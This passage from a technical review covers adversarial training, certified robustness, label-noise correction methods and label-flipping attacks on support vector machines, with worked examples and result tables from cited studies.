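In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. After standard adversarial training with PGD, robust accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. The gap was 16 points for TRADES and 8 for a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. This method also had the lowest clean accuracy, 73.98%, so a small gap does not by itself make a model good. The measurements are of finished models, so they do not show whether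 or when test accuracy started to fall.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why worst-case training might generalise poorly. A small change in the weights can make a different picture the worst one, so the gradient can jump from one training step to the next. This adds a term to their upper bound on the difference between training and test loss. The term grows with the number of training steps and the size of the permitted changes, and adding training pictures does not eliminate it. The bound is consistent with the experiments, though an upper bound cannot prove that overfitting will happen.

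The simplest remedy is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from when it was highest. Another is to train on new images. In most of the runs on which they based their predictions, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images that the network saw each one only once and had little opportunity to memorise it.

### Certified training

Certified training aims for a proof that no change within the ball can alter a prediction. One approach follows the range of possible values through the network. If each pixel in the two-pixel example can move by 0.2, the first lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and contributes between 1.6 and 2.4 to the score. The second lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and contributes between −0.7 and −0.3. The score therefore lies between 0.9 and 2.1, which is always positive, so no attack of this size can change the prediction.

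In this example the range is exact, but in a deep network it is usually too wide, because the calculation assumes that all the values in a layer can take their worst settings at once. Certified training therefore adjusts the weights both to classify correctly and to keep the calculated range narrow, which restricts what the network can learn. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and chooses the most common result. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

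A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the two limits were less than one percentage point apart. MNIST is an easy dataset, though. For large changes to CIFAR-10 images, Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified methods were not yet competitive with the measured robustness of adversarial training.

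### Realistic changes and random ones

Many realistic changes fall outside the norm ball. Anderson and colleagues' overview, for example, describes a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people still recognise but a network may not. The stickers change only a few pixels, but by far more than 8 levels. The ball therefore excludes some harmless changes, and Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that it also includes some changes that alter what a picture shows.

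In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on changes with no limit on their size, including coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, common kinds of image damage and artistic renderings. The best model misclassified 10.3% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. Six people identified more than 93% of pictures correctly even under the most opaque version of one pattern, but most of the models compared with them often became much less accurate under the faintest version.

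Zimmerli and colleagues then continued training a standard network with such patterns on half of its pictures. The network learned to handle new arrangements of shapes but not new colours. Choosing a more realistic uncertainty set may therefore not fix the problem, since protection may not extend far beyond the changes in that set. The experiment does not show how well norm-ball training handles realistic changes, because the patterns were the only changes used in training.

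PRBench addresses a different weakness of worst-case testing, which counts a picture as a failure even if only one change in billions is harmful. Its measure, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a correct prediction survives a random change $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f_w(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results for one type of network on CIFAR-10. The random changes are uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per value. The survival rates cover only pictures that the network classified correctly before the change.

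| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Survival, noise up to 0.03 | Survival, noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 25 |
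| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |

AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several PGD searches and trains on the attacked image with the largest surrounding region of errors. Because adversarial training did so well, Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes.

Their survival rates exclude pictures that a network misclassifies before any change, and adversarially trained networks have more of these. Multiplying survival by clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures that a network classifies correctly both before and after a random change. With noise up to 0.03, this share is 93.3% for training with uniform noise, 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for PGD. With noise up to 0.12, it is 79.5% for PGD, 66.4% for uniform noise and 44.6% for ordinary training. Training with Gaussian noise, which Zhang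 and colleagues also tested, matches PGD at this higher noise level with 79.6% and has a clean accuracy of 93.32%.

Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice if the only concern is mild random noise. It is a better choice when the noise is strong or of an unfamiliar type, and it is the only one of these approaches that helps against a deliberate attacker. PRBench also does not resolve the objection about realistic changes, because its results are for noise added to pixels, although the definition of probabilistic robustness allows any distribution of changes, including stickers or fog.

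### Fine-tuning language models on small datasets

The same min–max idea has recently helped language models fine-tuned on little data. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) applies it to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large model to a new task by training only a small number of weights. The training text was clean, and noise such as deleted words and typing errors appeared only in the test data.

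Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so Cohen and colleagues changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. They took one gradient-sign step of size 0.0001 and trained on the result. On a small part of Banking77, a dataset for sorting customers' banking questions, this raised accuracy with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, by 23.6 points on clean text and by 17.1 to 18.8 points on text with replaced, deleted or swapped words. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the gains were at most 1.3 points.

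Adversarial training raised clean accuracy here, whereas it lowers clean accuracy with images. The changes to the text are tiny, and with so few examples they may work mainly by preventing overfitting. Accuracy improved on both clean and noisy text, but it improved more on clean text, so the model lost more accuracy to noise than before. For this dataset, the result is better evidence that adversarial training helps with small datasets than that it protects specifically against noise.

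Typing errors needed a different uncertainty set because a missing letter can make a model split a word into unfamiliar pieces, which moves the embedding far outside a small ball. Cohen and colleagues listed every version of a sentence with one character changed and used the gradient to choose the one likely to do the most damage. In a test on the relations between pairs of words, with 1,000 training examples, this method raised accuracy on text with deleted characters from 60.67% to 65.14%, while the embedding method reached only 60.84%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 89.61% compared with 89.81%, so the gain here came from resistance to noise.

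For tasks in which the model writes an answer, another language model, GPT-5.2, produced paraphrases and misspelled versions of each training example, and the model was trained on whichever version caused the highest loss. With 200 training examples from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 47.28% to 52.20% on test questions in which words had been replaced by others that sound the same. On clean questions it rose by less than one percentage point. The embedding method requires one extra forward and backward pass for each batch, while the paraphrase method calculates the loss for every version of every example.

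## Labels wrong by accident: correcting the loss

Adversarial training protects a model against changes to an image but treats the image's label as correct. In well-known datasets, the share of wrong labels ranges from well under 1% to about 40%. If the errors are accidental and their rates are known, training can correct for them.

### How labels go wrong

Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* lists several causes of wrong labels. A picture may be too blurred or too tightly cropped to identify. Annotators may lack the necessary knowledge, have little incentive to take care, or click the wrong button. The list of classes can also cause errors. Someone who must choose between "dog" and "cat" has no correct answer for a picture of both, and ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Software that suggests labels, or copies them from one image to others,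 also adds mistakes.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2021) measured how often people hired online mislabel pictures. Workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. Taking the majority answer of three workers lowered this to 9.03%. For a harder test, the paper also introduced a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. The new labels are called CIFAR-10N, and a similar set for CIFAR-100 is called CIFAR-100N.

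Published datasets usually go through more checks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five people then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. Across ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the labels the software had not flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked trained staff to annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures from scratch and found about twice as many errors as Northcutt and colleagues.

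| Dataset | Labels examined | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test set | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Test set | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Test set | 2.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Test set | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Validation set | 5.83% (Northcutt and colleagues), about 12% (Volkov and colleagues) |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | Whole dataset | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per picture | Training set | about 18% |
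| Clothing1M (clothing pictures from the web) | Training set | about 38% |
| CIFAR-100N | Training set | 40.20% |

A wrong label is different from an ambiguous one. In Volkov and colleagues' data, 4,150 ImageNet pictures show a different class from the one on their label, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", and another 1,886 show none of the ImageNet classes. Together these make up the 12%. A further 15,279 pictures have correct but incomplete labels, such as a barbershop that also contains a television. Counting the incomplete labels as errors too would more than triple the error rate.

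Medical images can be ambiguous even when they show only one thing. Gala cites a dermatologist's review of 504 skin pictures, which found 3.4% wrongly labelled. For another 19.2%, the label might have been right, but only further tests could confirm it. No one can correct such labels from the picture alone, so the best a model can do is give each plausible diagnosis a suitable probability.

Difficult examples are also more likely to be mislabelled. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), about 36% of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models tend to get wrong, is mislabelled. Many of the models' apparent errors on it may therefore be correct answers.

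### Uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

A transition matrix $T$ describes how often each kind of mistake happens. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ ends up with the recorded label $j$, so each row adds up to 1. For the brain scans, let the first class be glioma and the second meningioma:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

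The hospital records 20% of gliomas as meningiomas and 30% of meningiomas as gliomas.

Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, is the simplest case. Every class has the same error rate, and every wrong class is equally likely. Class-dependent noise allows different rates, as in this matrix, so a truck can be mislabeled as a car more often than as a frog. With input-dependent noise, the rates also vary within a class, so a single matrix cannot describe them. For example, a blurred glioma image may be mislabeled more often than a sharp one.

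Human labeling errors depend on the input. Wei and colleagues divided the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures, then compared human errors in each group with artificial errors generated from the same average transition matrix. The human error rates differed between groups far more than chance could explain ($p\approx10^{-36}$), while the artificial rates were nearly the same in every group. Most correction methods still assume a single matrix, because estimating a separate one for every picture is much harder.

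### Forward and backward correction

A model trained without correction learns to predict the recorded label instead of the true one. Suppose that 90% of scans with a certain appearance are gliomas. The hospital will record $0.9\cdot0.8+0.1\cdot0.3=75\%$ of them as gliomas, so a well-trained model will give a probability of 0.75. Some diagnoses will also change, because the recorded label is more likely to be glioma than meningioma whenever the true probability of glioma is above 0.4. When that probability is between 0.4 and 0.5, the model will diagnose glioma even though meningioma is more likely.

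Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to correct for this when $T$ is known. Forward correction applies the noise to the model's prediction before comparing it with the label. If the model predicts the clean distribution $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$, the predicted noisy distribution is

$$T^\top p=(0.75,\;0.25)$$

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label. For a recorded meningioma, this loss would be $-\log 0.1=2.303$. Forward correction lowers it to $-\log 0.25=1.386$, because some of these labels are expected to be wrong. For a recorded glioma, it raises the loss from 0.105 to 0.288.

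Let $g$ be the distribution of clean labels for scans of a given appearance, so that the recorded labels follow $T^\top g$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted noisy distribution matches the recorded one, which means $T^\top p=T^\top g$. If $T$ has an inverse, the only solution is $p=g$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model therefore learns the clean probabilities without seeing a clean label. If both rows of $T$ were the same, $T$ would have no inverse, and the recorded labels would contain no information about the true class.

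Backward correction changes the losses instead of the prediction. It lists the loss for each possible label, here $(0.105,\,2.303)$, and multiplies the list by the inverse of $T$:

$$T^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.105\\2.303\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&-0.4\\-0.6&1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.105\\2.303\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.774\\3.621\end{pmatrix}$$

The loss is now −0.774 when the recorded label is glioma and 3.621 when it is meningioma. If the tumour is really a glioma, it is recorded as a glioma 80% of the time and as a meningioma 20% of the time, so the average loss is $0.8\cdot(-0.774)+0.2\cdot3.621=0.105$, which equals the loss for the correct label. If it is really a meningioma, the average is $0.3\cdot(-0.774)+0.7\cdot3.621=2.303$, which again equals the loss for the correct label.

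In theory, backward correction has the stronger guarantee, because its average equals the clean loss for every prediction, whereas forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same as under the clean loss. But individual backward-corrected losses can be extreme. If the rows of $T$ were $(0.55,\,0.45)$ and $(0.45,\,0.55)$, the two losses would be −9.8 and 12.2, and it would take many examples for them to average out to 0.105. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, forward correction usually gave better accuracy.

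### When the matrix is wrong

The matrix is rarely known in practice. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they then look for a picture that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence. If the picture shows an unmistakable glioma, its clean distribution is $(1,\,0)$, so the network's prediction should be close to $(0.8,\,0.2)$, the first row of $T$.

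They tested both versions with artificial class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, it changed 60% of the labels in every class to the next class in a group of similar classes. The figures are test accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise, no correction | 90.1% | 68.5% |
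| Noise, no correction | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Noise, forward correction with the true matrix | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Noise, forward correction with an estimated matrix | 77.6% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-100, forward correction removed almost all the damage when it used the true matrix but didn't help when it used the estimated one. Patrini and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few pictures per class to estimate the matrix. The noise rate also undermines the estimation method. If 60% of otters are labelled as seals and only 40% of seals keep their label, the picture most likely to have the label "seal" is an otter, so the estimate for seals comes from the wrong animal. At a noise rate of 20%, where this can't happen, accuracy was 63.5% without correction, 64.2% with the estimated matrix and 68.1% with the true matrix.

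Smaller errors in the matrix mainly distort the probabilities. For the scans that are gliomas 90% of the time, the corrected model gives a probability of 0.81 if the trainer assumes an error rate of 10% for both tumours. If the trainer assumes 30%, no valid probability matches the recorded labels, and the closest fit is a probability of 1.

Input-dependent noise has a similar effect even if the average matrix is exactly right. Suppose half the scans of each tumour are blurred. The rows of the matrix are $(0.95,\,0.05)$ and $(0.1,\,0.9)$ for sharp scans, and $(0.65,\,0.35)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for blurred ones, which average to the original $T$. If the true glioma probability is 0.9, a model corrected with the average matrix predicts a probability of 1 for a sharp scan and 0.67 for a blurred one.

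Wei and colleagues compared human errors with artificial errors that had the same average matrix. On the "worst" labels, forward correction was 7.1 percentage points less accurate with human errors. Uncorrected training was 9.0 points less accurate, so human errors are harder to learn from in general, and the comparison doesn't show that they are a particular problem for forward correction.

A small set of clean labels may improve accuracy more than correcting the loss. On Clothing1M, a network trained on a million noisy labels reached 68.94% accuracy without correction and 69.84% with forward correction, even though Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from pictures with both clean and noisy labels. Training on 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.19%. The best result, 80.38%, came from training on the noisy labels with forward correction and then on the clean ones. Patrini and colleagues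 did not try the same two steps without correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

### Losses that tolerate uniform noise

Some losses are unaffected by uniform noise, so nobody needs to estimate a matrix. Suppose a fraction $r$ of labels are replaced by a class drawn at random from all $K$ classes, which may happen to be the right one. The expected loss for a prediction $p$ is then

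$$(1-r)\cdot\text{clean loss}\;+\;\frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(p,k)$$

A loss is symmetric if the sum on the right is the same for every prediction. The noise then shrinks the clean loss by a fixed factor and adds a constant, so the same model remains best. According to *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), this holds if the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes. For class-dependent noise, the guarantee also requires the best model to have zero loss on clean data.

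Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels depends on the prediction. With two classes, the sum is 2.408 for the prediction $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and 1.386 for $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so uniform label noise favours less confident predictions. The mean absolute error (MAE) is $2-2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the label, and its sum is 2 for both predictions.

Training with MAE is slow, as *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out. A network converts its class scores into probabilities. If the labelled class has probability $p_y$, raising its score reduces cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p_y$ and MAE at a rate of $2p_y(1-p_y)$. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the rates are about 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for MAE. With MAE, the network therefore learns little from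 labels to which it assigns low probability, including correct labels that it has not yet learned.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all classes. For cross-entropy, this gives the unhinged loss:

$$-z_y+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. The loss summed over all possible labels is always zero, and the rate of improvement stays constant however implausible the label seems. But the loss can fall without limit as the scores grow, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the scores. They also combine the unhinged loss with MAE in a loss called $\alpha$-MAE, where $\alpha$ sets the share of each. This helped in their experiments on CIFAR-100.

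| Loss | Clean labels | 40% uniform noise | 80% uniform noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.25% | 47.75% | 14.74% | 45.49% |
| MAE | 16.74% | 7.29% | 2.42% | 5.62% |
| Unhinged | 74.65% | 59.90% | 20.97% | 42.56% |
| $\alpha$-MAE | 73.96% | 65.90% | 29.89% | 42.04% |

$\alpha$-MAE solves most of the fitting problem and does much better than cross-entropy under uniform noise, but it is about three points less accurate on clean labels. With 40% class-dependent noise, cross-entropy was the best of the ten losses tested, but that ranking depended on the training schedule. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the step size constant until near the end of training, $\alpha$-MAE rose to 65.01% and cross-entropy only to 49.08%. The theory covers only the best possible model, so it cannot predict this difference, which arises from the training process.

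### Softer labels

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the recorded class to all classes equally. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and two classes, the target for a recorded glioma changes from $(1,\,0)$ to $(0.95,\,0.05)$. Uniform noise would produce the same label on average, so smoothing adds to the noise in the targets and does not reverse it. Any benefit must come from discouraging extreme predictions, which makes it harder for the network to memorise wrong labels. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites evidence that smoothing reduces the effect of label noise but can flatten the predicted probabilities too much when noise is high.

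Label relaxation replaces the single target with a set of acceptable ones. *probly* (2026) defines this set as every distribution that gives the classes other than the recorded one a total probability of at most $\alpha$. A prediction inside the set has zero loss, and a prediction outside it has a loss equal to its KL divergence from the nearest member. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the recorded label is glioma, the predictions $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.99,\,0.01)$ both have zero loss, while $(0.6,\,0.4)$ has a loss of 0.226. This is a best-case method in the sense of the first section, because it compares each prediction with the most favourable target in the set.

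A small $\alpha$ offers little protection against a wrong label. If the tumour is a meningioma and the model correctly predicts $(0.05,\,0.95)$, the loss on the recorded label, glioma, is still 2.38, compared with 3.00 under cross-entropy. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) therefore uses wider sets for doubtful labels. Wider sets are more likely to include the true label but give the model less guidance. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) bases the width on the annotation evidence. It treats the probability of the best-supported class as a minimum and leaves open how the rest is divided, so a label becomes a range unless the annotators are unanimous.

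### Selecting and repairing examples

Networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, because correct labels follow patterns that many examples share. A large loss early in training therefore suggests a wrong label. Sample selection trains only on examples with small losses, and methods such as Co-teaching+ use two networks that choose examples for each other. DivideMix keeps the rejected images but treats them as unlabelled. Wei and colleagues compared these methods on human labelling errors, using the same type of network for each.

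| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority answer (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, "worst" (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.77% | 77.69% | 55.50% |
| Forward correction | 88.24% | 79.79% | 57.01% |
| Label smoothing | 91.57% | 82.76% | 55.84% |
| Co-teaching+ | 90.61% | 83.26% | 57.88% |
| DivideMix | 95.01% | 92.56% | 71.13% |

DivideMix did best by a wide margin, but it also uses two networks and blends pairs of training images. On clean CIFAR-10 labels it scored 95.37%, compared with 92.92% for cross-entropy, so a small part of its lead does not come from handling noise. Forward correction gained only one or two points, far less than it gains when the noise is artificial and the matrix is known.

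Selection by loss has to happen early in training. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks until they had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels in the "worst" set. A random wrong label then had a higher loss than a random correct one only 73% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Their alternative uses which weights an example would change. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient, but the relative sizes of its entries still reflect the mismatch between picture and label. The method compares this pattern with the average for each class, tries the closest other class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better. This ranked wrong labels above correct ones 94% to 96% of the time. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across 22 noisy settings.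 However, the method found only 11% to 18% of the wrong labels on ambiguous pictures, where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class.

Other methods repair labels instead of removing them. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CANOLA, which combines several of the ideas above. It selects examples whose labels agree with the predictions of two networks, uses them to estimate a transition matrix, and trains a network that takes the matrix into account. Once the loss has settled, it blends the network's predictions with the recorded labels and repeats the process. On six datasets, this reduced the number of wrong labels by about 25% on average, so a dataset with 20% wrong labels would still have about 15%. Because the network learns from the labels it corrects, a mistake it has learned may survive every round.

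### Accurate predictions with unreliable probabilities

Most of these results are accuracies, which do not show whether a model's probabilities are reliable. When a calibrated model gives a prediction a probability of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that label noise can make a model poorly calibrated even when it leaves accuracy unchanged.

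If uniform noise flips 20% of labels in a two-class problem, scans with a true glioma probability of 0.9 are labelled glioma $0.9\cdot0.8+0.1\cdot0.2=74\%$ of the time. A model trained with cross-entropy will learn 0.74, which leads to the same diagnosis but is much too low. A model trained with MAE will instead predict 1, because expected MAE is lowest when the more likely class gets all the probability, with or without noise. Either figure would mislead a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

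Olmin and Lindsten also question why MAE seems to resist memorisation. On MNIST with 30% or 50% noise, networks trained with MAE from random weights kept a high test accuracy. Networks that started MAE training from weights that had already memorised the wrong labels under cross-entropy continued to overfit, and had a lower training loss than those started from random weights. Memorisation was therefore still possible under MAE, but training from random weights got stuck before reaching it.

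Their criticism does not apply to forward correction with the true matrix, which recovers the clean probabilities given unlimited data. This is a good reason to correct the loss even when accuracy barely improves, but the recovery depends on a good estimate of the matrix, as the errors of 0.81 and 1 above show.

Another option is to adjust the model's probabilities after training, using a separate set of labelled examples. If those labels are noisy too, the adjustment can be unreliable, as *LWCal* (2026) shows for three standard methods. *LWCal* gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions. This again risks discounting correct labels where the model is wrong, so the method switches to a more cautious adjustment when contradictions are common. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses an estimated transition matrix for the adjustment instead.

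## Labels flipped by an opponent: robust support vector machines

A transition matrix describes labeling mistakes that happen at steady rates, but an attacker can ignore those rates and flip the labels that do the most damage. Much of the early research on such label poisoning concerned the support vector machine, whose mathematics shows which training examples determine the result.

### How a support vector machine uses its examples

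A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x-b$, where the number $b$ shifts the boundary. An example's margin is $m_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i-b)$, as in the first section apart from the shift. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1-m_i)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide empty band around the boundary. The second is the hinge loss, and $C$ sets how much it counts. This is the soft-margin SVM mentioned earlier.

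The solution also has a second form, with one number $\lambda_i$ per training example, called its dual variable:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j}\lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x,x_j)-b\Big)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. With $k(x,x_j)=x\cdot x_j$ the boundary is straight, and other kernels allow curved ones. In a trained SVM, $\lambda_i$ is 0 if the example's margin is above 1, $C$ if the margin is below 1, and from 0 to $C$ if the margin is exactly 1. Examples with a nonzero $\lambda_i$ are the support vectors. Deleting any other example would not change the boundary.

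### Wrong features and wrong labels in one framework

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derived robust versions of SVMs, logistic regression and decision trees for data with errors in the features, the labels or both. Most of their examples involve accidental errors or errors introduced by survey respondents. For instance, software that measures cell nuclei in digitised tumour images is imprecise, and women who answer a survey about contraception may not tell the truth. But the method is designed for the worst case, so it also applies to errors chosen by an opponent.

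For features, each input may move by a distance of up to $\rho$. The worst-case loss has the same form as in the first section:

$$\max\big(0,\;1-m_i+\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_{*}\big)$$

The norm $\lVert w\rVert_*$ depends on how one measures the move. In the first section, every coordinate could change separately, and the norm was the sum of the absolute weights. If $\rho$ instead limits the Euclidean distance, the norm is the Euclidean length of $w$. For the weights $(2,-1)$ and $\rho=0.2$, the margin then falls by about 0.45 instead of 0.6.

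This norm penalty sits inside the hinge, so an example far on the correct side adds no penalty. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary SVM, with its penalty outside the hinge, is equivalent to a robust classifier. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore argue that adding protection against feature errors to an ordinary SVM counts the same protection twice, and their version omits the usual penalty.

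### The worst flips for a fixed boundary

The opponent may flip at most $\Gamma$ labels. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's margin, so three training examples with margins 0.2, 1.5 and 3 would have margins $-0.2$, $-1.5$ and $-3$ if their labels were flipped.

| Margin | Loss before the flip | Loss after the flip | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
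| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An opponent who can flip one label flips the label of the example with margin 3, the farthest from the boundary, and raises the total loss from 0.8 to 4.8. When the weights are fixed, the opponent can find the worst flips by sorting the examples by how much each flip would increase the loss.

Training changes the weights, though, and the order of the increases changes with them. A standard trick from optimisation removes the sorting by charging the opponent a price $q$ for each flip:

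$$\min_{w,\,b,\,t,\,q\ge 0}\; \Gamma q+\sum_{i=1}^n t_i \quad\text{where}\quad t_i\ge 0,\;\; t_i\ge 1-m_i,\;\; t_i\ge 1+m_i-q$$

Here $t_i$ is the loss on example $i$, minus $q$ if the opponent flips its label. When $q = 3$, the opponent gains only from the flip that raises the loss by 4. The three values of $t_i$ are then 0.8, 0 and 1, and adding $q$ gives 4.8 again. Any $q$ from 2.5 to 4 gives the same total, and any other value gives a higher one, so minimising over $q$ recovers the worst case exactly. All the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve at large scale. It has one more variable than ordinary training on the hinge loss, and one more constraint per example. This fits Bertsimas and colleagues' general finding that robustness does not materially change the difficulty of the problem.

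The flip budget has to be chosen carefully. In the example above, shrinking all the weights and $b$ to zero also shrinks the three margins to zero, and the worst-case loss falls from 4.8 to 3. An opponent who can flip one label in three is so strong that, among all rescaled versions of this classifier, the one that gives every input a score of zero has the lowest worst-case loss.

Chen and Paschalidis formulate the problem with both kinds of error, in which the opponent both flips labels and moves the inputs. Suppose feature errors can cut each margin by 0.5. Alone, they raise the total loss by 0.5, all from the first example, because the other two have margins large enough to keep their loss at zero. One flip alone raises the loss by 4. Together they raise it by 5, because the feature error also adds to the loss of the example with margin 3 once its label is wrong.

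### Gains on real data

Bertsimas and colleagues compared the robust methods with ordinary and regularised ones on 75 datasets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository. Robustness improved the accuracy of the unregularised methods on new examples in most datasets. The gains were largest where the data had many features and the classes were hard to separate. A simple rule based on such characteristics predicted where robustness would help.

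| Method | Average gain over the unregularised version, where the rule applies | Average gain over the regularised version, where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Logistic regression | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Decision tree | 1.3% | not reported |

More than half of the gain for SVMs disappears when the comparison is with a regularised SVM, which most people would use anyway. The rule also came from experiments, so the averages may somewhat overstate the gain. The averages don't separate the effect of protecting features from that of protecting labels, so we can't tell which helped more. They also measure ordinary accuracy on new data, and a method could do well on that but badly against an opponent who flips labels, or the reverse. In artificial experiments, where Bertsimas and colleagues knew the true boundary, the robust SVM and logistic regression came closer to it than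 the other versions, with the clearest advantage in the worst cases.

In *Stable Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) later applied robust optimisation to a related problem, that a small change in the training data can produce a very different model. They tested their approach on 30 datasets with four methods, including SVMs and random forests.

The label version is easiest to understand for logistic regression. Under the logistic loss, a flip raises the loss by

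$$\log(1+e^{m})-\log(1+e^{-m})=m$$

which is exactly the margin. Guarding against $\Gamma$ flips therefore means adding the $\Gamma$ largest positive margins to the ordinary loss. Large margins come from large weights, so the penalty pulls the weights down. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties*, found this shrinkage when they extended the framework to choices among several options, such as walking, driving or taking a bus. They prove that the robust estimates are inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not bring them to the true values. But smaller weights also make predictions less sensitive to errors in new data, and on two datasets of people's choices the robust models predicted better than the usual ones.

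With more than two options, the label version stays exact, while the feature version becomes an approximation with a proven limit on its error. Either version suits travel surveys. Mo and colleagues cite a simulation in which misrecording 2% of choices biased a model's estimates by 15% to 25%. Those mistakes are accidental, so the results are evidence that worst-case training regularises well, but they provide little evidence about sabotage.

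### Does the opponent want the farthest point?

Bal and colleagues object to this choice because flips so far from the boundary are easy to spot and a soft-margin SVM limits their damage. They also see a problem with the min–max formula's objective, since an opponent wants errors on test examples and the hinge loss on training examples only roughly approximates those errors.

Bal and colleagues propose an opponent that attacks the support vectors. In the example with margins 0.2, 1.5 and 3, a trained SVM has dual variables of $C$, 0 and 0. Their opponent flips the point with margin 0.2, which has the maximum influence on the boundary, whereas the min–max opponent flips the point with margin 3, which has none.

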